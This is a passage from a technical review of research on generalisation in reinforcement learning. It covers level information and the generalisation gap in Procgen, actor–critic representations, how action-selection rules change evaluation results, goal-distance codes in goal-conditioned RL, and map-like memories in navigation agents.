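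The usual 200 training levels belong to the easier of two settings, in which agents train for 25 million steps. In the harder setting, Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of training levels, and the generalisation gap sometimes closed only with as many as 10,000. They also had agents play the training levels in a fixed order, moving on after each success. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but they did badly once the order was random, so they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. (Even a high return on new levels doesn't prove that an agent pursues the intended goal, since some CoinRun agents ignore the coin.)

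An agent has to recognise the level it is in to use memorised moves. If its representation contains enough information to identify the level, such as the background colour, the later layers can learn a separate routine for each level. These routines are useless on a new level, or harmful if it resembles an old one. Several researchers have therefore asked whether the amount of information about the level in a representation predicts how well the agent generalises.

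### Why values depend on the level

The idea that value estimation needs such information comes from *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021), which compares two levels of Ninja, a game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to the right. The opening scenes are equivalent apart from their colours, and in both the agent should move right. But a trained PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other. If each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999, the starting states have values of 9.76 and 9.51. Nothing relevant in the opening scenes explains the difference, so a network can predict both values only by recognising the levels, for instance by associating a black background with a short level and a blue one with a long level.

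PPO uses an actor to choose actions and a critic to estimate values, and the two usually share an encoder. Training the critic can therefore push level-specific detail into the representation that the actor uses. Raileanu and Fergus trained PPO agents on 200 to 10,000 levels and found that agents trained on more levels made larger errors in predicting values but scored higher on new levels. This fits the idea that sharing an encoder hurts generalisation, but more levels are also harder to memorise and provide more varied experience, so they could raise both the errors and the scores even if sharing an encoder did no harm.

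Raileanu and Fergus got better evidence by changing the network. They gave the critic its own network and trained the actor's network to predict advantages, meaning how much better an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Advantages depend less than values do on how much of the level remains. With PPO's score set to 100, this agent scored 131 on training levels and 162 on held-out ones. On four games, a version that kept the separate critic but trained the actor's network to predict values did worse on held-out levels, so the separate critic alone does not explain the gain. Adding a loss meant to hide how far an episode had progressed raised the held-out score only to 164, a difference well within the variation between runs.

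### Level information and the gap

Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024), in *DRED*, measured the level-specific detail directly. Let $Z$ be the representation and $L$ the training level. The level information is the mutual information

$$I(Z;L)=\sum_{z,l}p(z,l)\log\frac{p(z,l)}{p(z)\,p(l)}.$$

Suppose an agent trains on four equally common levels. The level information is $\ln 4=1.39$ if the representation always identifies the level, $\ln 2=0.69$ if it only separates two of the levels from the other two, and 0 if it has the same distribution in every level. With 200 levels, the maximum is 5.30.

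Using a theorem by Bertrán and colleagues, they argue that level information limits the gap:

$$\text{gap}\le\sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{|L|}\,I(Z;L)},$$

where $|L|$ is the number of training levels and no value is larger in size than $D/2$. CoinRun pays at most 10, so $D=20$. An ordinary PPO agent had a level information of 2.29 there, which gives a limit of 3.0, and the measured gap was 0.8. In Heist, which also pays at most 10, the level information was 3.68 and the limit 3.8, yet the measured gap was 5.1. The estimate came from a linear classifier, which can miss information, but even the maximum of 5.30 gives only 4.6. Discounting and differences between runs may explain part of the excess. The supervised-learning result behind the theorem also concerns information about the whole training set, which can be much larger than the information needed to name one level. The formula is a good reason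 to expect a relation, but it is not a dependable limit when researchers fill it in this way.

The experiment covered all 16 games, with five methods of choosing the next training level and five runs of each. The linear classifier predicted the level from the shared representation. When agents drew levels uniformly, it identified the correct level out of 200 in 49 per cent of cases. Across all games and methods, level information had a correlation of 0.6 with the generalisation gap. Kendall's rank correlation was 0.5, so about three quarters of all pairs were in the same order on both measures.

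Some of this could reflect differences between games. In Maze, the agent sees the whole layout, so every level is easy to recognise whatever the training method. But the relation also appears within some games. Across the five methods, the Spearman correlation calculated from the published averages is 0.9 in BigFish but -0.2 in Heist. In BigFish, replaying the levels with the largest value errors cut the classifier's accuracy from 67 to 17 per cent and the gap from 6.3 to 2.1.

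Garcin, Doran and colleagues explain this effect with the argument from Ninja. A small value error suggests that the network has memorised the level, so choosing levels with large errors keeps the agent away from those it has begun to memorise. However, the correlation between value error and level information was only -0.18, so this can explain only part of the pattern.

The averages over all games show a more serious limitation. Scores are percentages of the held-out score under uniform choice.

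| How the agent chooses levels | Level information | Training score | Held-out score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least level information | 2.00 | 113 | 97 | 16 |
| Largest value error, mixed with least level information | 2.60 | 171 | 131 | 40 |
| Largest value error | 2.61 | 170 | 130 | 40 |
| Largest value error, mixed with uniform choice | 2.84 | 171 | 125 | 46 |
| Uniform choice | 3.31 | 153 | 100 | 53 |

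Ranking the five methods by level information gives the same order as ranking them by gap (the two gaps of 40 differ slightly before rounding). The rank correlation between level information and the held-out score is 0. The method that reduced level information most had the smallest gap but also the lowest held-out score, because its agents learned less on the training levels too. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the gap but not the return.

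Other kinds of information may not even correlate with the gap. *The Sandbox Environment for Generalizable Agent Research (SEGAR)* (2022) estimated how much PPO's representation reveals about the factors that define each environment, such as the masses of objects. It found no relationship between these estimates and performance across different numbers of training levels.

### Separate encoders for the actor and the critic

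If the critic needs level-specific detail and the actor doesn't, separate encoders should learn different information. In *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) tested this on Procgen with PPO and two related algorithms. After training, they recorded representations from 4,096 steps of play on the training levels and estimated four quantities from the distances between neighbouring points. In the table, $Z'$ is the representation one step after $Z$, $A$ is the action taken in between and $V$ is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the episode. The last two columns give the change for PPO when separate encoders replace a shared one.

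| Measure | High when the representation | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I(Z;L)$ | Reveals the training level | -20% | +35% |
| $I(Z;V)$ | Predicts the reward still to come | +37% | +41% |
| $I((Z,Z');A)$ | Reveals, together with the next one, which action the agent took | +23% | -48% |
| $I(Z;Z')$ | Makes successive steps recognisable as a pair | -96% | +324% |

A hypothetical assembly line shows why the actor and critic need different representations. The agent accepts good parts and rejects defective ones. The ideal actor needs only two representations, one for "accept" and one for "reject", and the current one doesn't help predict the next. The critic has to represent how many parts are left, because each adds to the future reward. That number differs between levels and falls predictably with each step, so the critic's representation holds more information about the level and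 about what comes next. It may also lack what the actor needs, since the actor can't tell from the number of remaining parts whether the current one is defective.

The example also shows why the best amount of level information isn't always zero. If one level has more defective parts than another, an ideal actor will be in its "reject" state more often there, so its state alone gives some information about the level.

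Separating the encoders improved PPO's scores on both training and held-out levels. The second encoder's extra weights don't explain the gain, because the separated agent still did better than a shared one with four times as many weights. Raileanu and Fergus had warned that separation alone leaves the actor with too weak a training signal. In the newer experiments, separation worked without advantage prediction when the critic trained on each batch of experience nine times and the actor once.

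The measures were less successful at predicting which agents would do well. When the last two measures are both at their maximum, the representation is Markov, meaning that the current representation and action are enough to predict the next representation. Researchers often want this property, but the sum of the two measures had no significant correlation with performance. The actor improved while losing nearly all of $I(Z;Z')$, a measure similar to the dynamics awareness that seemed helpful in the maze experiments. The two findings can both be right, because the maze encoders belonged to DQN agents, which learn values as a critic does.

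Garcin, McInroe and colleagues do not report a correlation between level information and held-out return, and their comparisons are mixed. MICo, an auxiliary task that arranges states by differences in value, usually increased the actor's level information and lowered its scores. Data augmentation raised scores for all three algorithms but hardly changed any of the four measures. Phasic policy gradient (PPG), a relative of PPO, is the clearest exception. The table shows how much of the images' level information the actor's representation kept.

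| Algorithm | Shared encoder | Separate encoders |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 65% | 52% |
| PPG | 70% | 76% |

PPG's actor kept more level information than PPO's, yet PPG generalised better. At intervals, PPG trains the actor's encoder to predict values, which should be harmful if value prediction always encourages memorisation. The proposed explanation divides value information into two parts:

$$I(Z;V)=I(Z;V\mid L)+\big[I(Z;L)-I(Z;L\mid V)\big].$$

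The first part applies within any level. For example, standing next to a bomb lowers the expected reward. The part in brackets depends on the level, as when a black background means a short level. PPG trains on value predictions in batches 32 times as large as in its ordinary updates, with more varied experience, which should favour the first part. When the researchers varied the batch size, performance and value information rose only with large batches, while level information rose mostly because of the extra training updates. Total level information therefore cannot distinguish harmful memorisation from detail that the policy can safely ignore.

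The measures also depend on which states the agent visits. After separation, the actor's value information rose by 37 per cent, even though the actor was no longer trained to predict values. The share of the available value information that it kept hardly changed, going from 89 to 90 per cent. But the policy changed, because the critic's estimates influence it, and the agent visited states whose images contained more information about their value. To compare encoders fairly, a researcher would have to measure them on the same images.

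### Predicting returns from the weights

Another approach examines the network's weights instead of the representation they produce. In *Leveraging weights signals*, Moulin, Elbers and colleagues (2025) trained 3,000 PPO agents on CoinRun, each on 20 levels, and measured their average return on 500 unseen levels. They trained another set on Minigrid, where the agent crosses a small maze to reach a goal. Each of these agents trained on one maze and was tested on 1,000 unseen ones. All the agents were small three-layer networks.

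They then trained two kinds of predictor to estimate an agent's average return on unseen levels from its weights. One was a convolutional network that treated the weights as the pixels of an image. The other received summary statistics for each layer, chosen from the mean, variance and five percentiles. The table gives the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual returns.

| Predictor | Minigrid | CoinRun |
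|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.941 | 0.423 |
| Network using summary statistics | 0.885 | 0.568 |

A correlation of 0.568 accounts for about a third of the variation between agents. Moulin and colleagues fitted a separate predictor to each environment and never tested one on a game it had not been fitted to. The useful statistics also differed between the two environments, so it is doubtful that one predictor would work for both. To use the method on a new game, a researcher would first have to train and test many agents on it.

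The predictors' target is the return on new levels, which avoids the problems with using the generalisation gap. But weights change as an agent learns, so a predictor may mainly measure how far each agent has progressed. The CoinRun agents trained for only 150,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the usual 25 million, and many may have barely begun to play well. The paper doesn't compare its predictors with the simplest alternative, predicting an agent's return on new levels from its return on the training levels.

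Moulin and colleagues also added the predicted score to PPO's training objective, so that training adjusted the agent's weights to raise the prediction. They trained 30 agents with this addition and 30 without it in each environment. The modified agents had higher average returns on unseen levels throughout training. This result gives stronger evidence than the correlations do that the predictor detects something useful, but the modified agents may have learned faster on all levels.

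### Which policy, and compared with what?

Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, shows that a trained agent can have two very different scores on new levels, although all the work above assumes it has only one. PPO's policy gives each action a probability. A researcher can test the policy by drawing actions at random according to these probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable action (greedy selection).

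Keshari trained 48 PPO agents on eight Procgen games for 8 million steps and tested each with both sampled and greedy action selection. He compared their returns with a random floor, the return of a policy that chooses uniformly among the 15 actions on the same levels. On Miner's held-out levels, the floor was 1.17. The trained agents averaged 5.93 with sampling and 0.60 with greedy selection. All six were above the floor with sampling and below it with greedy selection.

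A policy can do worse than chance in this way when it is unsure. Suppose an agent faces a wall on its left and gives moving left a probability of 36 per cent, up 34 and down 30. With greedy selection it pushes against the wall forever. With sampling it will probably move away on the next step. Keshari considers this repetition a plausible explanation but did not isolate its effect. He tested another explanation, that several buttons with the same effect split the probability of the best move, but adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing did not raise the greedy returns. In FruitBot, greedy selection did better than sampling, scoring 25.8 against 22.9.

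The rule for choosing actions affects any attempt to predict returns from a representation. Each Miner agent has the same encoder and weights under both rules, so a measure computed on a fixed set of images stays the same, while the return it should predict differs by a factor of ten. Keshari checked the code behind 12 earlier Procgen projects. All 11 that tested PPO-like agents on held-out levels sampled the actions, but nine of them didn't set the rule explicitly in the line of code that runs the test.

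The floor also changes the meaning of a gap. These are average returns after 8 million steps.

| Game and rule | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap | Floor on held-out levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot, sampled | 18.12 | 18.35 | -0.23 | 1.67 |
| CoinRun, greedy | 3.76 | 3.57 | 0.19 | 3.28 |
| Miner, sampled | 7.48 | 5.93 | 1.55 | 1.17 |
| Miner, greedy | 1.21 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.17 |
| Heist, greedy | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 3.15 |

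The gap between performance on training levels and unseen levels is close to zero in both StarPilot and CoinRun. The StarPilot agents had learned to play and did equally well on unseen levels. The greedy CoinRun agents were on average no better than random play, so their small gap is not evidence that they generalised. In Miner, greedy selection more than halves the gap by making performance much worse on both sets of levels. Judging generalisation by the gap alone would therefore favour greedy selection, even though the agents play worse.

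The same thing happened when Garcin, Doran and colleagues trained agents on the levels with the least level information. In Dodgeball, those agents scored 1.0 on training levels and 0.9 on held-out ones. Agents trained on uniformly chosen levels scored 4.6 and 1.6, so they played better on both sets even though their gap was 30 times as large. Both scores of the low-information agents were below 1.5, the minimum score Cobbe and colleagues use for Dodgeball, which comes from an agent trained without seeing the screen.

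A large gap can be equally misleading when the held-out return is at the floor. After 25 million steps, Keshari's Heist agents scored 6.94 on training levels, well above a floor of 3.54, but 3.00 on held-out levels, where the floor was 3.15. One of the two encoder designs he compared had a significantly smaller gap than the other (3.41 against 4.47). This would normally count as evidence of better generalisation, but neither design did clearly better than chance on held-out levels. In such a game the gap is the training return minus a constant, so a measure that predicts the gap predicts how well the agent learned its training levels.

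Keshari's agents had less training than usual, and he covered only half of the Procgen games, so the problem may be rarer among stronger agents, though longer training did not remove it in Heist. The random floor is also a lenient standard. His Dodgeball agents beat it (1.09 against 0.47 when they sampled actions), but they too scored below 1.5.

He also found a fault in his use of centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common way of comparing two sets of representations, to test whether an encoder treats training and held-out levels differently. CKA requires corresponding rows of the two sets to come from the same image, which is impossible when the levels differ. Comparing training levels with other training levels gave about the same score as comparing them with held-out levels, and shuffling the rows made the score drop sharply, so it had mostly reflected how far into an episode each image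 came.

A better test of a measure would be how well it predicts held-out return above the floor, among agents with similar training returns and with the action rule fixed in advance. Subtracting the floor from the training and held-out returns also shows how much of an agent's skill carries over. The sampled Miner agents scored 6.24 points above random play on training levels and 4.76 above it on held-out levels, so they kept 76 per cent of their advantage. The Heist agents trained for 25 million steps kept none of their advantage on held-out levels.

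## Corrupting a goal representation on purpose

Most of the evidence so far compares representations from different training runs, which differ in many ways. In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) instead damaged only the agent's representation of its goal (here called the goal's code). They did this by known amounts and left the rest of the agent alone, so a third factor such as training time cannot explain their results. Their agents do goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, in which a single policy receives the current state and a goal, such as a place in a maze, and has to reach the goal in as few steps as possible.

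### Describing a goal by its distances

Park, Mann and Levine (2025), in *Dual Goal Representations*, proposed describing a goal by how long it takes to reach it from every state:

$$\varphi(g)=\big(d^*(s_1,g),\dots,d^*(s_K,g)\big),$$

where $d^*(s,g)$ is the smallest number of steps from $s$ to $g$. In a corridor of ten cells numbered 0 to 9, a goal in cell 7 becomes the list (7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 1, 2). In a maze, two places on opposite sides of a wall have nearly the same coordinates but can have very different lists.

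Park and colleagues proved that such a list contains enough information to act optimally. In a deterministic environment, the agent can look up the distance to the goal from each state it could move to next, then move to the closest one. The list also ignores details that do not affect travel, so two pictures of the same goal against different backgrounds have the same list. The proofs assume exact distances, which are rarely available. In practice, a network learns one vector for each state and another for each goal, whose dot product predicts a transformed distance. The goal's vector then serves as the code for that goal.

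Park and colleagues tested the learned codes on 13 tasks from *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark in which agents learn only from recorded behaviour. With an algorithm called GCIVL, average success was 34 per cent with raw goals and 41 per cent with the learned codes. The whole gain came from the five robot-arm tasks, where the average rose from about 30 to 50 per cent. On the eight tasks in which a point or a robot moves around a maze or an arena, it went from 37 to 36 per cent.

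### Goals farther away than in training

Distances might also help an agent reach goals farther away than any it trained on. Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this ability horizon generalisation. Their argument relies on the triangle inequality,

$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g),$$

where the two sides are equal if the waypoint $w$ lies on a shortest path. An agent that always takes the action with the shortest remaining distance can therefore take the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there. Myers and colleagues proved that if such an agent acts optimally for all pairs of states less than $c$ apart, it acts optimally for all pairs. The proof repeatedly doubles the range. A journey of nearly $2c$ has a waypoint within $c$ of the start, and the right first move towards the waypoint is also right for the goal.

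The theorem assumes that the agent has mastered every short journey in the environment, so it does not cover areas missing from training. Real agents also make errors that build up with distance. Myers and colleagues describe this with $\eta$, the share of its success an agent keeps when the distance doubles. An agent that always reaches nearby goals reaches 51 per cent of goals eight times as far away if $\eta=0.8$, and 12.5 per cent if $\eta=0.5$.

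In a simple navigation task, a network built to satisfy the triangle inequality had an $\eta$ of about 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for networks that used the straight-line distance between two representations. Agents that did about as well with the final goal as with waypoints generally had a higher $\eta$, but this is a correlation across a handful of methods. An agent that acts at random is an exception, because it fails with or without waypoints. When Myers and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot on goals up to 10 metres away, some methods also reached more distant goals, but none did so perfectly.

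### Exact, damaged and random codes

Sakib and colleagues used OGBench's mazes because exact distances within them can be calculated. Their main test was antmaze-large, where a four-legged robot receives 29 numbers, two of which give its position. The agent learns from recordings of a robot walking to random places in the maze, then must complete five preset journeys in the same maze.

To build the exact code, the researchers picked 256 landmarks from the recordings and ran a breadth-first search from each. The search marks the cells next to the landmark as one step away, their neighbours as two, and so on until it has covered the maze. A goal's code is the list of its distances from the landmarks.

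They could not judge the quality of a code with an ordinary probe, because the probe learned the distances itself. A small neural network predicted them almost perfectly from the learned code, from the goal's raw coordinates and even from a random projection. Min-plus decoding avoids this problem because it has nothing to train. It estimates the distance between a state and a goal by trying a detour through each landmark $a_i$ and keeping the shortest:

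$$\hat d(s,g)=\min_i\big[d(a_i,s)+\varphi_i(g)\big].$$

Suppose the ten-cell corridor has landmarks in cells 0, 4 and 9, and the agent is in cell 2. Its distances from the landmarks are 2, 2 and 7. A goal in cell 7 has the code (7, 3, 2), so the detours through the three landmarks take 9, 5 and 9 steps. The estimate is the shortest of these, 5, which is correct. For a goal in cell 9, with the code (9, 5, 0), the estimate is 7, also correct. If noise raises the middle number of the first code from 3 to 8, the detours become 9, 10 and 9. The estimate for cell 7 rises to 9, so cell 7 appears farther away than cell 9. The quality score is the Spearman correlation between estimated and true distances over many pairs of states and goals, so such mistakes lower it.

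The researchers added noise at four strengths, either to all the distances or only to the farthest quarter. They drew the noise once, so each goal always had the same wrong code. They also tried a code without distances, which gave each cell 256 random numbers.

On antmaze-large with GCIVL, success was 30.0 per cent with the exact code, 32.2 with the learned code and 31.9 with the random one. The strongest noise on far distances left nearby goals in almost perfect order but partly reversed the order of the most distant ones (correlation -0.41). It lowered success by only 6.4 points, and by 5.1 with CRL, an algorithm that learns to recognise which goals a recorded journey later reached. Across the different kinds of noise, quality and success correlated at between 0.21 and 0.27, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few settings.

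The experiment cannot rule out a modest effect. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the exact and learned codes runs from -11.3 to +6.9 points, which is wide when success is about 30 per cent. Across nine combinations of maze and algorithm, the exact code did clearly better than the learned one in two and clearly worse in one. Chance alone would rarely produce three clear differences out of nine, so the choice of code probably matters in some of these mazes, but exact distances are not consistently better.

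Each noisy setting in the other mazes had only two runs. In pointmaze-large with CRL, success was 43.0 per cent with the exact code and between 14.7 and 31.5 per cent with noisy ones. But the weakest noise reduced success more than the strongest, and results varied so much between runs that Sakib and colleagues draw no conclusion from them.

### The same code on the agent's own position

The researchers then attached the same kinds of code to the agent's current state. The table gives the percentage of successful journeys on antmaze-large with GCIVL.

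| Code | Describing the goal | Added to the agent's state |
|---|---|---|
| Exact distances | 30.0 | 64.7 |
| Strong noise on far distances | 23.6 | 77.6 |
| Random numbers | 31.9 | 71.5 |

Every code for the state at least doubled the success rate, and the exact distances helped least. With CRL, which already succeeded on 80.8 per cent of journeys, an exact code for the state added 9.2 percentage points.

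The codes above need a map of the maze, so Sakib and colleagues also tested position features, which need only the agent's coordinates. They multiply the two coordinates by a fixed random matrix $B$ and add the sines and cosines of the results to the observation:

$$\tilde s=\big[s;\ \sin(2\pi B\,xy);\ \cos(2\pi B\,xy)\big].$$

A single wave that repeats every eight cells along a corridor gives cell 0 the pair (0, 1), cell 1 the pair (0.71, 0.71) and cell 4 the pair (0, -1), so neighbouring cells have similar features and distant ones can have opposite features. A wave that repeats every half cell would give all three cells the same pair, and moving a quarter of a cell would flip the signs of both numbers. With 128 waves of different lengths and directions, the agent gets 256 new numbers that together identify its position.

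Position features raised GCIVL's success from 32.2 to 83.9 per cent on antmaze-large and roughly doubled it in a maze with a humanoid robot. Features with long wavelengths worked best. A wider policy network made no difference, and rescaling the two coordinates to match the other inputs lowered success to 7.1 per cent, so neither extra capacity nor a better scale explains the gain. Sakib and colleagues think the policy needs inputs that make places easy to distinguish, but they do not know exactly why this helps so much. The gain is large partly because GCIVL does badly in this maze. In OGBench's own tests, CRL reached 83 per cent and HIQL, which uses intermediate goals, reached 91 per cent.

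The way the goal was encoded also mattered. The agent succeeded only 15.7 per cent of the time when it received the goal as a raw observation, and using random numbers for each cell instead roughly doubled that rate. The learned code's advantage over raw goals in this maze may therefore have little to do with distances and more to do with giving each place an easily recognised label. Even when the agent already had position features, replacing the raw goal with the learned code raised success by a further 12.9 percentage points.

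### When a better goal code does help

The benefit of exact distances can depend on how the network combines the goal's code with the state. In the main tests, the agent received the two side by side. The researchers also tried cross-attention, in which the current state determines how much weight each number in the code gets. With cross-attention in both the policy and the value function, success rose from 30.0 to 63.2 per cent with the exact code, but only from 32.2 to 36.1 per cent with the learned one. Given this 27-point gap, it is too strong to say that improving the goal's code cannot help in this maze. However, the network did not seem to be calculating shortest paths, because it gave more weight to the landmark nearest the goal than to the one that min-plus decoding would choose. Testing a random code with cross-attention would show how much of the gain depends on distances.

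Exact distances had also helped in an earlier test by Park and colleagues, on the puzzle Lights Out. Pressing a button switches that button and its neighbours on or off, and the player has to produce a given pattern. Agents that received distances from 64 random patterns learned faster and solved more puzzles than agents that received the raw board. The test did not include a learned code, although Sakib and colleagues describe the result as a win for an exact code over a learned one. Park and colleagues also used the distance code for both the goal and the current state, so the improvement may have come largely from the state. The puzzle result is therefore compatible with the maze results.

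Robot-arm tasks are a bigger gap in the evidence because the learned distance codes had produced their gains there. Sakib and colleagues tested only cross-attention with the learned code on these tasks. Adding cross-attention made results slightly worse on one task and no better on the other. They did not corrupt the goal codes, so their main finding does not show that code quality is unimportant in robot-arm tasks.

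Hyeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations*, found that it can matter a great deal. Suppose an agent stands at 5 on a number line and the goal is at either 4 or 6. A code that gives only the agent's distance to the goal is 1 in both cases, so the agent knows how long the journey will take but not which way to go. Hyeon and colleagues measure this loss as

$$\Delta_A=I(A;G\mid S,Z),$$

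the information about the best action $A$ that the goal $G$ would add for an agent that already knows the state $S$ and the code $Z$. If the two goals are equally likely, the loss is one bit. In a small grid world with two movable cubes, where they could calculate this loss exactly, success followed it much more closely than it followed the corresponding loss of information about values. A code that kept only the direction to the goal did well, although it left out the distance.

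The next experiment used agents in which a planner picks intermediate goals and a second policy carries them out. Replacing a code trained to predict values with one trained to predict actions raised success from 26 to 42 per cent with two cubes and from 1 to 28 per cent with four. Raw intermediate goals keep all the information about the goal, but success with them was only 27 per cent with two cubes, probably because the planner has to predict each intermediate goal and raw goals contain too much irrelevant detail.

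These results fit the maze experiments if corruption removed the order of the distances but left each place recognisable. The goals at cells 4 and 6 can be told apart by the full list of distances, since their distances from cell 0 are 4 and 6, or by a random code for each cell. With recordings from all over the maze, the network could learn which way to go for each code, whatever numbers the code contained.

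That would not work in a new maze. A random code for an unfamiliar place gives the agent no information about how to get there, while distances from known landmarks still show which of them are nearby. Position features could also mislead the agent, because the same coordinates may now lie beside a different wall. Sakib and colleagues tested only new journeys within a familiar maze. They also did not restrict training to short journeys, so they did not test horizon generalisation. OGBench includes recordings in which no journey is longer than four cells, and repeating the corruption experiment on those would test whether accurate distances help an agent go farther than it did in training.

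## Maps and world models inside agents

An agent in an unfamiliar building has to find out where the walls are as it travels, unlike the agents that Sakib and colleagues tested in a familiar maze. A good internal map seems likely to help. Researchers have found map-like structure in several successful agents, but they have rarely checked whether agents with better maps do better in new places.

### What counts as a world model

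A map is one kind of world model, a term that researchers use loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it covers models that predict how an environment changes, video generators and learned simulators, among others. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a working definition for the inside of a network. Let $w$ be the state of the world, $\alpha(w)$ the observation it produces and $\phi$ the function that computes the representation. The representation contains a world model $m$ if some simple function $g$ satisfies

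$$g\big(\phi(\alpha(w))\big)=m(w)$$

for every $w$, at least approximately. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, $w$ is the living room, $\alpha(w)$ is the camera image and $m(w)$ is the robot's place on a floor plan. The function $g$ is a probe, and it has to be simple because, as with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, a powerful probe could do the work itself.

Further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* if no equally simple function can read it from the input. If the camera printed the robot's coordinates in a corner of each image, the robot's model would fail this condition. It is *emergent* if no simple function can read it from the output, which excludes a network that has to output the robot's position. It is *causal* if changing it changes the output to match. If a researcher edits the activations so that $g$ places the robot beside the sofa, the robot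 should steer as if it were there.

This definition covers only the current state of the world, so a map qualifies even if the network cannot predict what an action would do. The definition also does not depend on performance. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table without containing anything worth calling a model. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether agents with world models generalise better.

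### Navigating without sight

Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, trained agents without vision to navigate 3D copies of real buildings. At each step, the agent receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to where it started. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 10 degrees or stop, and it succeeds if it stops within 20 centimetres of the goal. It can detect a wall only when a step forward moves it less than usual. The agent's recurrent network updates a memory of 3,072 numbers at every step, and this memory starts empty on each journey.

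The agents trained with a version of PPO for about 2 billion steps in 483 scenes. In 18 unseen buildings, they reached the goal on 95.1 per cent of journeys, with a path efficiency of 62.9 per cent. Path efficiency is the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled, averaged over all journeys, with failures counted as zero. A hand-written method that follows walls, and is given the better direction at every wall, scored 46 per cent on this measure. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, reached the goal about as often as the blind agents but had a path efficiency of 83.0 per cent.

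Agents without memory almost never succeeded, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel. To find out what the memory contained, Wijmans and colleagues trained a separate network to predict from it which nearby places were open floor. In unseen buildings, the predicted and true maps overlapped by 32.5 per cent on average, measured with the Jaccard index that Burns and colleagues used for object outlines. The overlap was only 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained network that travelled the same routes, so learning to navigate had made the map easier to decode.

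The decoder supplied some of the map. When an agent had followed one wall, the decoder often predicted a second, parallel wall, as in a corridor, which it could do only because it had learned what buildings are usually like.

The researchers then copied the final memory into a second blind agent and trained this agent to repeat the journey. Its path efficiency was 85.0 per cent, 22 points higher than the first agent's. The copied memory explains only part of this gain, because second agents that started with an empty memory were only 13 points less efficient than those with the copied one, and the test left out journeys on which the first agent had failed. The memory was equally useful for travelling back from the goal to the start. Second agents with the copied memory skipped detours and took shortcuts through places the first agent had never visited, for example by crossing a room diagonally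 instead of following its walls.

The shortcuts show that the memory contained useful information about the layout. They are weaker evidence that the first agent used this information as a map, because the second agent was itself trained to read the memory. The experiment therefore does not fully establish that the first agent's map was causal in Li and colleagues' sense.

The paper also doesn't test whether better maps predict better navigation. It compares a trained network with an untrained one, and, as with the Atari encoders, two networks are too few to show a trend. Another result in the paper comes closer. Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single building with fixed coordinates. It reached every goal there, almost always by the shortest route, but none in a new building. This shows how much training in many buildings matters, but the comparison with the agent trained that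 way doesn't include a measurement of either agent's map.

In the other result, an agent with a depth camera navigated almost perfectly, but maps decoded from its memory overlapped with the true ones by 40.1 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for an untrained version. The trained agent scored higher on a different accuracy measure, by 61.8 to 53.1 per cent. An agent that can see the walls has less need to remember them, so it may navigate very well even if a map is hard to decode from its memory.

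### Learning a maze on the spot

Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, trained a recurrent agent in thousands of random mazes on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent saw only the 3 by 3 block of cells around it. Whenever it reached the goal, it returned to the start with its memory intact and could look for a shorter route. It reached the goal in 96 per cent of 10,000 unseen mazes.

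The researchers turned each path into a small image and searched for patterns in the agent's activations that correlated with patterns in these images. The ten strongest matches all had correlations above 0.8. When the researchers disturbed the matching activations, success fell by half and the paths doubled in length, which shows that the agent relies on these activations. But activations that control movement will correlate with the path even if the agent has no map of the walls. The researchers also studied well-trained agents and did not test whether agents with a closer match navigate better.

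Other agents learn in context, which means they adapt to a record of earlier exploration, given as input, without changing their weights. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a transformer to do this on 5 by 5 grids and on branching mazes similar to the labyrinth that Halvagal and colleagues used. They gave it the best action as the correct answer during training, so reinforcement learning did not shape its weights. In a new grid with unfamiliar observations, it scored close to the maximum when its record contained a single reward. It took shortcuts in more than 60 per cent of tests, compared with 2 per cent for random choices.

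Fang and Rajan found that the transformer's representations came to reflect the structure of each environment and aligned across environments whose observations looked different. However, its decisions did not resemble standard planning with a model. The transformer seemed to store intermediate results while it processed the record and retrieve them when it had to act. A map-like representation therefore doesn't imply that an agent plans by simulating routes.

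This structure, too, came from a successful network, because Fang and Rajan trained five versions and analysed the best one in their main results. They could have ranked all five by how well their representations matched the grid, and again by return, as a small test of whether a closer match predicts higher return.

An agent's world model can also be accurate for a training environment but wrong for a new one. In *Context and Diversity Matter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways for a network to predict what will happen in an unfamiliar environment. With environment recognition, the network uses its record of experience in the new environment to find the most similar training environment, then predicts from what it learned there. Its error bound never falls below the difference between the two environments, however long the record is. With environment learning, the network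 builds its predictions from the record itself. In a simplified setting, its error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the length of the record, so four times as much experience halves the bound.

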